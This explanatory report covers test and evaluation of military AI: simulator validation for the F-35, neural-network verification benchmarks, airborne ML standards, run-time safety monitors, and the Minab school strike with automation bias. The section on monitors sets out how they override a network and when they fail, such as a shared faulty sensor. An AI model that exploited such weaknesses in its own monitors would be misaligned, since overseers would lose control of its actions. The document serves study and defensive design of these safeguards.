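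The dummy targets on a test range have to suit the sensor. A plywood launcher may look convincing to a camera but reflect radar differently from a steel one, so testers learn little if a radar-based recogniser does not identify it as a launcher. DOT&E wants ranges to have enough movable replicas of enemy air-defence vehicles, with realistic coatings and radar reflections, and with the camouflage and decoys that enemy crews typically use.

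Replicas of this kind represent the enemy's current methods. In a more demanding test, an opposing team sees the results of each round and may change its methods before the next. Testers can then measure how far performance drops and how long developers take to retrain the model to handle a new method.

### Checking a simulator

Live tests cannot cover every combat scenario, so testers also use simulators. To verify a simulator, engineers check that its program does what the designers specified, for example that a simulated radar signal weakens with distance according to the chosen formula. To validate it, they compare its predictions with measurements from live trials. An official then accredits it for a stated use, because a simulator good enough for training pilots may be unsuitable for measuring how far away a sensor detects a missile.

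Suppose a simulator predicts that a sensor will detect an aircraft at 42 kilometres. In ten live flights the average is 40 kilometres, with a standard deviation of 4. With 95% confidence, the simulator's error is

(42 − 40) ± 2.26 × 4 / √10 = 2 ± 2.9 kilometres

where 2.26 is the standard multiplier for ten measurements. This interval runs from about −0.9 to 4.9 and includes zero, so it is tempting to say that the simulator agrees with reality. But fewer flights would make the interval wider and even more likely to include zero, so this rule rewards testers for collecting less data.

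It is better to decide in advance how large an error the intended use can tolerate. If the limit is 4 kilometres, ten flights are not enough to accredit the simulator. After 40 flights with the same average and spread, the interval would run from 0.7 to 3.3 kilometres. The simulator would then be clearly too optimistic, but by less than the limit.

This result applies only to conditions like those of the flights. The error could be much larger in dust, or with a different type of aircraft. Engineers can extrapolate with some confidence if the simulator relies on well-understood physics, but the measured limit on its error no longer applies.

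Some trials cannot be run live. In the F-35's open-air tests, the opposing side could not fire real missiles at the pilots. Instead, a computer on the range calculated each missile's path, and a model predicted whether the aircraft's sensors would have detected it. If so, the model showed the pilot a warning. The model assumed perfect tracking and could report radar detections even when the radar was on standby. DOT&E judged that the simulated warnings were very probably much better than the aircraft could manage in combat, and that they sometimes skewed engagements in the F-35's favour. Nobody can calculate how large this effect was, because flight safety rules forbid the necessary tests with live missiles.

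Even a "live" trial can therefore depend on an unvalidated model. The F-35's main simulator represented air-to-air missiles in much the same way as the open-air trials did, so agreement between their results would be weak evidence that either represented real missiles accurately.

Testers can also keep the real system and simulate only its surroundings. DOT&E's *2023 Annual Report* describes accredited tools that fed live Patriot batteries simulated combat scenes, including simultaneous missile, cyber and electronic attacks. The battery's own computer and crew respond, so engineers don't have to model either. Such a test could include a friendly aircraft with faulty identification equipment, like the Tornado in 2003, but only if testers think to add one.

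### Eight years for the F-35 simulator

The F-35's main simulator is the Joint Simulation Environment. Pilots sit in F-35 cockpits inside domes that display the outside world, and Lockheed Martin, which makes the aircraft, supplies a digital model of it called "F-35 in a box". Other programs simulate the enemy's air defences. Current or former military pilots fly the enemy aircraft from similar cockpits, so they can adapt in ways a scripted enemy cannot.

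The F-35 needed a simulator because no open-air range could provide dense, layered defences with the latest enemy systems. Lockheed Martin managed the work until 2015, when the F-35 programme office transferred it to a government team in Maryland. According to DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*, a chapter in its annual report for 2021, the office expected to finish in 2017, but the schedule slipped by nearly a year every year. The team had underestimated the effort needed to combine so many models and validate the result against flight-test data. The Pentagon had hoped to decide on full-rate production in December 2019, but Navy Times' *DOD delays key F-35 tests, lowering chance of 2023 production decision* (2023) reports that simulator delays repeatedly postponed the decision.

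The programme's executive committee accredited the simulator "with limitations" on 1 September 2023. The 2023 edition of DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)* reports 65 remaining deficiencies, which affected the model of the aircraft, the simulated battlefield and other friendly and enemy systems. DOT&E examined the measures meant to compensate for them, decided that the test would be adequate and let it go ahead. Pilots attacked defended targets in 31 trials, defended against enemy aircraft in 11 and defended against cruise missiles in 22.

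The team finished all 64 trials by 21 September, according to Military Times' *F-35 program finishes years-late tests needed for full production* (2023). Testing took about three weeks, after eight years of preparation. By the end of that month, 628 F-35s had been produced for the US armed forces, so any design fault the trials revealed could already be in hundreds of them.

In *Statement by Dr. Douglas C. Schmidt*, DOT&E's director told Congress that the F-35's operational test was adequate for the scenarios and conditions in its plans (Schmidt, 2024). The test also included 89 open-air trials and 75 live weapon events. DOT&E's detailed report is more guarded about the simulator. It says that limitations in the cruise missile trials, which made up 22 of the 64 trials, "effectively precluded" an end-to-end assessment of the F-35's performance in that role. The explanation is redacted.

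The simulated aircraft also ran the software version from the start of formal testing in 2018, which DOT&E accepted because later versions had added little. The simulated aircraft did not suffer the breakdowns seen in the open-air trials, so the results describe how well the F-35 fights when everything works. On average, only 30% of the real US fleet could perform all its assigned missions in the year to September 2023.

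The public cannot see how DOT&E weighed all this. POGO, the watchdog group that obtained DOT&E's report, notes in *F-35 Testing Report Reveals Problems with Production Decisions* that the report's overall conclusions are redacted. The Pentagon approved full-rate production on 12 March 2024, about a month after DOT&E issued the report.

Each new version of the aircraft's software needs a new model and new checks. Developers first flew version 30R08 in December 2021, and engineers began adding the matching model to the simulator in August 2024. They expected to complete its accreditation at the Maryland site early in the fiscal year that began in October 2026, nearly five years after the first flight. DOT&E wants a new model for each software release, but the programme planned to fund only two more under its initial contract for the current upgrade.

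Retraining a target recogniser creates a similar problem. Testers can run the new version in the same simulator, but it may react to a quirk of the computer-generated images that did not affect the old version. They therefore need to repeat at least part of the comparison with real images after each retraining, even when developers retrain a model overnight, as Maven's have done.

### Simulation, AI and autonomy in the 2025 report

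In the year to September 2025, DOT&E refused one test plan and one master plan because the programmes lacked the resources to verify, validate and accredit their simulations. It approved 87 test plans and 28 broader test strategies or master plans. It also judged the testing of 26 systems and found it adequate for 16, partly adequate for six and inadequate for four. Inadequate simulation was among the reasons for the lower ratings.

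Validated models of enemy weapons are scarce. Recent Navy programmes for electronic warfare on ships had only two threat models validated by the intelligence agencies. DOT&E warns that rival powers are developing weapons faster than the Defense Department can produce validated, detailed models of them.

For autonomous systems, DOT&E calls for investment in credible synthetic ranges, where engineers can connect real software or hardware to a simulated world. It also asks for test environments where several uncrewed systems can operate together safely, and for more people skilled in software integration and data analysis to quantify the risks of AI-enabled systems.

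The department's own rules do little to encourage this. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) compared the department's test policies with the practices of leading companies, which include giving testers access to digital twins, or virtual copies of a product. The policies for the two acquisition routes that account for most weapons spending largely left out these practices.

DOT&E's report has chapters on dozens of programmes, including a truck and a torpedo, but none on the Maven Smart System.

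## Proofs about neural networks and limits enforced in operation

Engineers can prove some things about a trained network, as they can about ordinary code. They state a region of inputs X and a set of acceptable outputs Y, and a program called a verifier tries to establish that

f(x) ∈ Y for every x ∈ X

The verifier either proves a stated property of the network, finds an input that violates it (a counterexample), or runs out of time. This doesn't require understanding what the network's parameters mean, because they are fixed after training and the network is then a very long formula.

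### Passing a range through two neurons

A neuron in a typical network adds up its weighted inputs and replaces a negative total with zero. Engineers write this as ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Take a tiny network with one input x, two neurons a and b, and an output y:

a = ReLU(x), b = ReLU(−x), y = a + b

Suppose the engineers want to prove that y stays below 1.5 for every x from −1 to 1. The simplest method passes the whole interval through the network. It finds that a and b each lie between 0 and 1, so their sum lies between 0 and 2. This range is correct but too loose to prove the property, because the method ignores that a and b are never positive at the same time.

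Splitting the problem into cases solves this. If x is positive, b is 0 and y is at most 1. If x is negative, a is 0 and y is again at most 1, so the property holds everywhere. But each neuron can double the number of cases, so a network with n neurons may have 2ⁿ cases.

Modern verifiers reduce the splitting by using straight lines as bounds. If a neuron's input z ranges from a negative number l to a positive number u, then

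ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l)

For the two neurons here, the bounds are (x + 1)/2 and (1 − x)/2. Their sum is 1 for every x, which proves the property without splitting the problem into cases. Larger networks usually still need some splitting, because the lines are only approximations and their errors accumulate from layer to layer.

### Advice for avoiding a collision

The best-known networks in this field come from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. An early version looked up its advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, too big for certified aircraft computers. Developers trained 45 small networks to reproduce the table in under three megabytes. Each network takes the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds as inputs, and scores five possible pieces of advice: no turn, or a weak or strong turn to either side.

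Each network has 300 neurons and so up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method that splits a neuron into cases only after repeated attempts to settle it in other ways have failed. Splitting about a tenth of the neurons often settled the rest.

Researchers proved that 42 of the 45 networks never advise "clear of conflict" in certain encounters with an aircraft directly ahead. A property about distant, slower aircraft took about 110 hours to prove for 41 networks, and the method ran out of time on the other four. The method also found an input for which one network's advice disagreed with the table, confirming a fault that had appeared in simulations.

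Another property failed on 35 networks, but the engineers judged their behaviour acceptable. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice, so they may recommend a turn even when the other aircraft is far away. The attempted proof exposed a poor specification, which is a matter of validation.

Verifiers have since become much faster. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. The tools proved 139 and found counterexamples to the other 47.

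Collision avoidance is unusual because the table provides a complete set of correct answers. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) used these answers to correct networks for two simplified collision-avoidance systems. They compared each network with every entry in its table and stored the entries it got wrong in a second, smaller table. The software checks the small table first and runs the network only if it finds no entry there. The best networks reproduced at least 97% of the data, and for one system the network and small table together were almost a thousand times smaller than the full table. The combination is right for every entry in the full table, but this check doesn't cover inputs that fall between entries.

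### What the 2026 tools can handle

The winner of the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. Its results varied greatly from one set of problems to another:

| Networks and property | Problems | Proved | Violated | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, 300 neurons each: advice stays within stated limits | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Image classifier with 138 million parameters: small pixel changes don't alter the label | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
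| Simplified object detector: it still finds the object after small pixel changes | 72 | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Two classifiers for 100 kinds of object: same property as the large classifier | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Six classifiers trained to be easier to verify, on problems chosen for difficulty: same property | 60 | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| Three traffic-sign classifiers: same property | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The difficulty of verifying a network depends on more than its size. The traffic-sign classifiers have fewer than two million parameters, yet no tool proved anything about them. Two of them had scored over 95% on German test images, so high accuracy does not guarantee that a network will withstand small changes.

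The object detector is the closest of these to a target recogniser, but its developers shrank it considerably and gave it images of only 52 by 52 pixels. The property requires at least one box to identify the original object with enough confidence, but it allows extra boxes, so a detector could satisfy it and still raise false alarms.

Verifiers have bugs too. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a required counterexample. The winner made one such error, and an unfinished tool made 955. The second-placed tool, vibecheck, made none. It was written in two months, mostly by the AI model Claude Opus 4.8.

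Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a false "proved" is detected only if someone finds a counterexample. On one set of 200 problems about image classifiers, the verifier ACT reported proving all of them, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. ACT received full points because no other tool found a counterexample. Its results may well be right, but it gave ten wrong answers on other problems, and the set's designers warned that the set might not expose unsound verifiers. The organisers eventually want to require proofs that a separate program can check, as is already common for ordinary code.

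### No formula for a hospital

The claim that small pixel changes do not alter a label is easy to write as a formula. For an image x and a limit δ, it is:

if |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ δ for every pixel i, then label(x′) = label(x)

A verifier can work with a property stated only in numbers and comparisons. To prove that a network recognises hospitals, engineers would first have to define the set of all images that show a hospital. Nobody knows how to write that definition as inequalities between pixel values. If engineers could write it, they could use it to detect hospitals without the network.

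The formula also doesn't require the label to be correct. A network that labels every image "launcher" satisfies it for every image and every δ. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network labels correctly and for which a verifier proves that small changes won't alter the label. One classifier in the 2026 competition had an ordinary accuracy of 83.5% and a certified accuracy of 66.0% for changes of up to 2/255, or 0.8% of the brightness range. A network of the same design, trained to withstand changes four times as large, had an ordinary accuracy of 57.2% and a certified accuracy of 35.5%. Training a network to withstand larger changes can greatly reduce its ordinary accuracy.

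A passing cloud can easily change brightness by more than 0.8%. Camera movement is even harder to cover in a proof, because every pixel along an edge may change sharply. In a set of problems about indoor robots, the tools proved 93 of 100 claims that a camera movement does not change the label, but the movements were as small as a hundredth of a millimetre, far smaller than the shaking of a drone's camera.

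Researchers can describe larger changes with a second network that generates images. The verifier treats the two networks as one, whose input is a few numbers that control, for instance, the distance to a vehicle. A proof then covers every image that the generator produces from numbers within the stated range. If the generator draws snow unrealistically, the proof may not hold for real snow, so someone has to validate the generator against real images, as with any other simulator.

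Engineers can also replace a vague requirement with a measurable one. *Integrating High-Level Requirements to Low-Level Tests with Machine-Readable V&V Specifications* (Arief, Akarma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a service that must not offer a diagnosis based on a poor image. The paper turns this requirement into a rule that rejects images with a "blur metric" above 0.35, and names the variance of the Laplacian as the metric. But this variance is normally higher for sharp images, so the rule, read literally, rejects sharp images and accepts blurred ones. Software could provably follow the rule and still accept blurred images. The example also includes a test that the service rejects every image in a blurred set, which would reveal the mistake.

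### The model that was tested and the model that flies

A proof or test result applies to one particular model, and the one that runs on an aircraft may differ slightly. Developers usually train a model on large computers and then convert it for a smaller one, which may store numbers less precisely. The order of additions can also change the result. In common 32-bit arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 is 0, because the computer rounds away the 1, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 is 1.

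A forthcoming aviation standard deals with this problem. The European standards body EUROCAE calls it ED-324, and its American partner SAE calls it ARP6983. Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, describe the standard's development process as W-shaped because it joins two of the V-shaped cycles that engineers use for ordinary software. In the first cycle, developers train and verify a model, then write an unambiguous description of all its calculations. In the second, other engineers build the on-board version from this description and show that it preserves the trained model's behaviour and properties.

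The two versions need not give identical results. Write f for the true answer, f₁ for the trained model and f₂ for the on-board version. For any input,

|f − f₂| ≤ |f − f₁| + |f₁ − f₂|

Suppose software that estimates a helicopter's weight is allowed an error of at most 100 kilograms, and the trained model's largest error on the test data is 90. The on-board version meets the limit on those data if it never differs from the trained model by more than 10 kilograms. If the trained model's largest error were 100, the two versions would have to match exactly. For a classifier, if no score differs between the two versions by more than ε, the label stays the same whenever the trained model's top two scores are more than 2ε apart.

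Valot and colleagues found that on-board versions of a neural network can keep the required properties even with less precise numbers. But their method compares the versions on a finite dataset, so it doesn't rule out a larger difference on some other input.

EUROCAE invited comments on a draft of the standard in August 2025 (*Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). The standard was still unpublished on 2 October 2026, according to *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026). *WG-114*, the web page of the EUROCAE working group responsible for the standard, gives a target date of 31 December 2026.

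The standard covers only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before use, and only functions whose failure would have consequences classed as minor or major, which excludes the two most severe categories in aviation. The weight estimator in *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (2026) is a more typical application than a fighter's flight controls. The standard does not yet cover reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. EUROCAE plans to publish an analysis in June 2027 of what the standard lacks for it.

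Civil regulators are also still writing their rules. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that the European Union's aviation safety agency published its first proposed AI regulations in November 2025, and that a second proposal will apply them to particular areas of aviation. Military authorities often borrow civil standards but do not have to follow them. The requirement to compare the tested and deployed versions of a model would be worth borrowing for a target recogniser, especially if developers compress the model to fit on a drone.

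### A simple component that can take over

Engineers can also let a network behave unpredictably and limit the harm it can do. They add a run-time monitor, a simpler component that they can check thoroughly and that overrides the network when necessary. The system repeats the following steps many times a second:

1. The complex controller, such as a neural network, proposes a command.
2. The monitor predicts where the aircraft will be at the next check if it follows the command.
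3. The monitor works out if a prepared fallback manoeuvre, such as a pull-up, would still keep the aircraft safe from there.
4. If so, the command goes through. If not, the fallback takes control until the danger has passed.

The fallback has to start while it can still work. Take an aircraft descending at v metres per second, with a fallback that takes t seconds to begin and then accelerates the aircraft upwards at a. With a safety margin m, the monitor must switch at a height of at least

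h = vt + v² / (2a) + m

At 150 metres per second, with a delay of one second, an acceleration of 40 metres per second squared and a margin of 50 metres, the aircraft needs about 480 metres. If a heavy load halved that acceleration, it would need about 760 metres, and a monitor set for 480 would act too late.

A short argument shows that a monitor works. A state is recoverable if the fallback can keep the aircraft safe from there. The monitor allows a command only if the aircraft will still be in a recoverable state at the next check, so an aircraft that starts in a recoverable state will be in one at every check. The argument does not depend on how the network chooses its commands, so developers can retrain the network without redoing the proof. They must redo the proof if they change the aircraft's weight, engines or sensors enough to make the monitor's predictions wrong.

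A monitor, like a human reviewer, is much less useful if it tends to fail when the network does. This can happen if the monitor and the network share a sensor, because a wrong altitude reading, for example, may cause both to fail.

### From the F-16 to uncrewed fighters

The US Air Force has used a system of this kind, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, on F-16 fighters since 2014. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about five times the force of gravity. Here the complex controller is the pilot, who may be disoriented or unconscious. In 2016 the system saved a student pilot who had passed out during a hard turn over Arizona.

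The system's designers ranked avoiding crashes third, after doing no harm and not getting in the pilot's way. Pilots switch off a system that keeps interrupting them, and fighters often have to fly low, so the system waits until almost the last moment. This leaves less room for errors in the map or in the predicted path.

The X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16, has flown with AI agents in control. DARPA reported that its teams made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023. The tests included dogfights against a crewed F-16, in which the two aircraft came within about 600 metres of each other. Safety pilots were on board throughout and did not have to take over during the dogfights.

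These flights provide little evidence of how often the agents would fail. Even if all 21 had gone perfectly with unchanged software, they would only have shown, with 95% confidence, a failure rate below about 13% per flight. The tests' safety depended mainly on limits built into the aircraft and on pilots who could take control. A safety pilot also sat in the cockpit when an AI agent from the German company Helsing flew a Swedish Gripen E fighter on three flights in May and June 2025.

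The first two prototypes in the US Air Force's programme for uncrewed fighters, the YFQ-42A and the YFQ-44A, flew in August and October 2025. The programme separates the software that flies the aircraft from the mission software, so different companies can supply and update the two. The separation also makes it easier to put a stable, well-checked layer around software that changes often. Because the aircraft has no pilot on board and may lose contact with the ground, it needs a fallback it can carry out by itself, such as climbing, circling or flying home.

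### Altitude, place and time

A monitor can also restrict the use of weapons. It might allow a shot only if the target's coordinates are inside an approved zone, the approval has not expired, and the target is at least a set distance from every listed protected site. Engineers can express each condition as a comparison between numbers and prove that the software enforces it, however badly the recogniser performs.

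The set distance must allow for errors in locating the target as well as the reach of the blast. Commentary on Maven's use in Ukraine suggests that these errors can reach 50 metres, and an enemy who jams or fakes satellite navigation can make them much larger. The monitor also does not protect a clinic that is missing from its list.

A rule that targets must be lawful is much harder to enforce. Lawfulness can depend on what a person is doing, what a building is for, and how the harm an attack would cause to civilians compares with its military advantage. No sensor measures these directly. Engineers could add a second neural network to judge them, but it would need as much testing as the first and might make the same mistakes.

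The reply to an electronic "friend or foe" signal is one of the few direct signs of a target's status. A monitor that blocks fire at any aircraft giving a valid reply would be simple to build and verify. It would not have saved the Tornado in 2003, which sent no reply. That would have required a stricter rule, blocking fire unless there was positive evidence that the target was hostile. Such a rule would also block fire at any enemy missile that the battery could not identify in time.

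A safe fallback is easier to choose for a ground-collision monitor than for an air-defense system, since pulling up is nearly always safer than hitting the ground. Holding fire would have saved the two men in the Tornado shot down by a Patriot battery, but 28 soldiers died at Dhahran when a Patriot battery did not fire.

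## Wrong intelligence data and the human check: the Minab school strike

A monitor that keeps weapons away from schools can protect only the schools on its list. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, US missiles destroyed Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School in the southern town of Minab, which American targeting records still classed as part of a naval base. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published by the Los Angeles Times, gives the fullest account of how this happened and draws on information from officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry.

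Casualty figures differ. Airwars, a London group that tracks recent conflicts, has identified 157 of the dead, including 123 children aged 13 or younger, and puts the total between 157 and 168, according to an Associated Press reconstruction in The Philadelphia Inquirer, *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*. Iranian state media reported at least 168 children and 14 teachers killed. Amnesty International puts the toll at 156, including 120 children, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*.

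### What is official

The Defense Department has confirmed little except that it is investigating. Adm. Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, said in March that American forces were using "advanced AI tools" to sift data in the campaign and that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot. The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility for the strike on the school. President Trump said in the summer that he didn't think the United States had done it, then conceded in July that old intelligence or an American mistake was possible. In September a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to Hindustan Times.

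Almost everything else comes from satellite images, public records and anonymous officials. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible. A general from outside Central Command then led a longer inquiry and submitted findings in April. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported in mid-October that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth intended to withhold the report until after the elections at the earliest. Draft defence bills in both houses of Congress would force its release. The department does not appear to have released the report by early December. After a drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, the department took responsibility and gave details in less than a month.

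### How a school stayed on the target list

The school building was once part of a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps navy. Satellite images examined by The New York Times show that it was fenced off from the base between 2013 and 2016. Nearby watchtowers were removed, three public entrances were opened, and the walls were painted blue and pink. A 2018 image shows a soccer pitch and painted rows for assemblies. The school was also easy to find without satellite images. The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* describes its website, and Reuters found it in Iranian business listings.

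The military's record of the site was out of date. The Defense Intelligence Agency keeps a database of thousands of potential targets, each with its own number and an agency responsible for updating it, according to *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), a Washington Post article in The Philadelphia Inquirer. The main database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years late, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

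In 2019 an analyst noticed the changes at Minab and recorded them in a digital tool that was not linked to the target database. A US official told the Associated Press that the analyst had identified the building as a school. The Decoder reports that staff reviewed the site several times but nobody changed the record. In a letter to Hegseth, Kaine (2026), a Democratic senator, asked why the school had "continued to be revalidated" and what formal procedure an analyst could have used to challenge a target. The intelligence agency also concentrated on Iran's missiles and did not treat the Iranian navy as a high priority.

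The staff could also have caught the error before the attack by checking the target record against newer imagery, as intelligence officers are supposed to do when a record is old. The databases carried warnings that records on Iranian targets were out of date. Senior commanders bypassed these warnings for "expediency", according to two sources quoted in Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. Analysts had started to update the records, but they began with mobile and more threatening targets and left fixed sites largely unverified, according to Aydogan (2026), *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*.

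US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and planners had only days to assess them. The Maven Smart System did in several minutes much of the target-list preparation that had taken staff hours in past conflicts. The school was entered into Maven under its old classification, and Maven's output included it among the recommended targets for the first day. US doctrine includes an optional step called target vetting, in which analysts check the accuracy of the underlying intelligence. The public does not know whether anyone ordered this step.

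No one from the civilian-harm team looked at the site either. These teams map where civilians live and work, and suggest ways to strike that endanger them less. Hegseth, who also cut the department's testing staff, had reduced the teams by about 90%, and Central Command's had shrunk from ten people to one. Their review was not mandatory but had become routine. The officials who described the inquiry could not say whether a review would have raised doubts about the school.

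### Working software, wrong record

The school strike could have happened even with flawless computer-vision models. A model would have been right to report a large building at those coordinates. The label that made the building a target came from a record that people had written and nobody had corrected. Retraining a model fixes faults it learned from bad training data, but it does not correct a false entry that the platform looks up while in use.

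An ordinary accuracy test could have counted "Revolutionary Guard facility" as the right answer for the school if testers had taken the ground truth from the military's own target database. Mislabelled test images cause the same problem. To find an outdated record, testers need a source independent of the database, such as a recent image and someone to examine it.

Records go stale at a rate that testers can estimate. If a share h of buildings changes use each year, the share of records that are wrong after t years without an update is

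1 − (1 − h)ᵗ

CNN's sources said that much of the intelligence behind the opening strikes was more than ten years old, so even a low rate of change could have left many errors in it. If 1% of buildings change use each year, about 9.6% of ten-year-old records would be wrong. Most of those buildings would not have become schools, and military sites may change use more or less often than this.

This suggests that software could block any target that nobody has examined in a recent image. The rule has to use the date of the image, because otherwise a reviewer could make an old record count as current by approving it without new evidence. Even so, checking the date would not have been enough at Minab. The Decoder cites a New York Times report that the imagery used was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, after the walls, the separate entrances and the soccer pitch had appeared. Someone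 looking at that image could have seen a school, but would have had to ask what the building was for.

The warnings in the database were a weaker version of this rule, since commanders could set them aside. People are also less likely to heed warnings when most records carry one. If 600 of 1,000 targets are overdue for review and ten of those 600 are civilian buildings, a commander who checks any one warning has a 1 in 60 chance of finding a serious mistake. Someone in a hurry might therefore skip them all, which would leave the ten civilian buildings on the list.

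### People or software?

Two weeks after the strike, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reported the same view from former military officials and people familiar with the campaign. They said the compound was a fixed site, probably from a list that analysts had compiled over decades, and that the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets. People missed the changes in the images, or saw them and did not update the database. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake because it can take in far more information than analysts.

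Six months later, officials involved in the Pentagon inquiry told Bloomberg that some staff at Central Command had relied too much on Maven and had expected it to flag stale or inconsistent records. It is unclear why they expected this. Palantir, which makes the platform, responded that it was not responsible for the quality of the data or for spotting gaps in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software had failed. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the data. They added that users' understanding of such tools often comes to differ from the contract terms.

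These accounts mostly fit together. Albergotti's sources explain how the false record arose, and Bloomberg's explain why staff may not have questioned it in February 2026. The record was wrong years before anyone put it into Maven. A similar mistake happened without AI in 1999, when US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had used outdated maps and mistaken the building for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. The military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site, much as some later planners reportedly assumed that Maven would.

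How much Maven contributed is still uncertain. The Washington Post's sources said it suggested and ranked targets and supplied their coordinates, but a former senior official told the paper that the site was probably already on a target list. The Decoder writes that Anthropic's language model Claude, which was built into Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, but The New York Times reports that Claude does not create targets directly. Nearly all of these sources are anonymous, and some may have reasons to blame a contractor, another agency or staff cuts.

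Testers could easily have found the mismatch over what Maven was supposed to do. Before an exercise, they could ask users which errors they expect the software to catch, then compare the answers with the specification. If half the staff believe that the platform checks the age of a record when it does not, the testers have found a gap in the process without running any software.

### The reviewer as validator

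Intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders would normally have considered the school before the launch. According to The New Indian Express's summary of the Bloomberg investigation, confidence in the site's military classification remained high at every stage.

The number of reviewers matters less than what they look at. Suppose five people review a target, and each has a 50% chance of noticing that the record is wrong. If their chances are independent, the error gets past all five about 3% of the time. Now suppose each has only a 10% chance of consulting anything besides the record, and a 50% chance of spotting the error if they do. The error gets past all five with a probability of

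(1 − 0.1 × 0.5)⁵ ≈ 0.77

or 77%. A commander who sees five approvals may take them for five pieces of evidence, but if all the reviewers relied on the same record, there is only one.

Verification means checking that the coordinates match the record and that the record shows a permitted type of target. Validation means finding out what is actually at the coordinates. The laws of war require validation, since an attacker must do everything feasible to confirm that a target is military, as Human Rights Watch's *Iran* explains. Albergotti's sources said that human reviewers would have checked the targets in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. But without comparing old and new satellite photos, they would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military.

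### Experiments on taking advice

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn report one of the largest experiments on automation bias in a military setting. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants could change their initial answer after seeing advice from either a human analyst or an AI system, and the researchers examined what made them more likely to switch.

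People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust the system. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and this tendency levelled off among the most knowledgeable. People's confidence in themselves, the difficulty of the task and claims about the adviser's competence also made a difference. The results suggest that a short introduction to AI might make reviewers too trusting, but Horowitz and Kahn did not test this, because they measured what people already knew instead of training some of them. The participants were also members of the public, and no lives were at stake.

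Colin Holbrook and colleagues tested a harsher case in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). Participants in a simulated drone mission briefly saw images marked as enemies or civilians, then had to remember which was which and decide whether to fire. A robot gave its opinion before they made their final choices. Its advice was random, yet when it disagreed with participants, they changed their identification in most cases, and their performance got much worse. Most had no military training, and the images were too brief for anyone to be sure. People with no other information will naturally give weight to a second opinion, and a reviewer who sees only the platform's own record of a target is in the same position.

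Better evidence does not solve the problem if people stop looking at it. *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, showed this with a simulated flight task. Students monitored gauges that were always correct, and some also had a computer aid that was usually right but sometimes failed to announce an event. Students with the aid missed about 41% of the events it failed to announce, although the gauges still showed them, while students without it missed about 3% of the same events. Those with the aid had relied on it instead of reading the gauges, much as some staff at Central Command reportedly relied on Maven to notice stale records.

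### The Patriot crews of 2003

Professional crews make similar mistakes under real conditions. The Tornado was the first of two allied aircraft that Patriot batteries shot down in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. An American F-16 pilot later fired a missile at a Patriot radar that seemed to be about to engage the F-16, but nobody died. On 2 April a battery shot down the second aircraft, a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet, and killed its pilot, Lt. Nathan White.

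In the Hornet's case, the display showed a ballistic missile that did not exist. Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) recounts that, after the Tornado's loss, crews kept their launchers on standby so that the system could not fire by itself. When the false missile appeared, an officer ordered the launchers made ready in preparation for firing. But the battery was still in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as they were ready. The officer did not know that the order would cause a launch, and the procedure had one fewer human approval than it appeared to have.

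The Defense Science Board's task force pointed out that Patriot radars observed far more friendly aircraft than enemy missiles. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the main phase of the war, while Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles. With about 60 batteries operating, radars may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a tiny rate of misidentification could be expected to kill someone. A crew member who had seen hundreds of correct classifications would have had little practice at recognising a wrong one.

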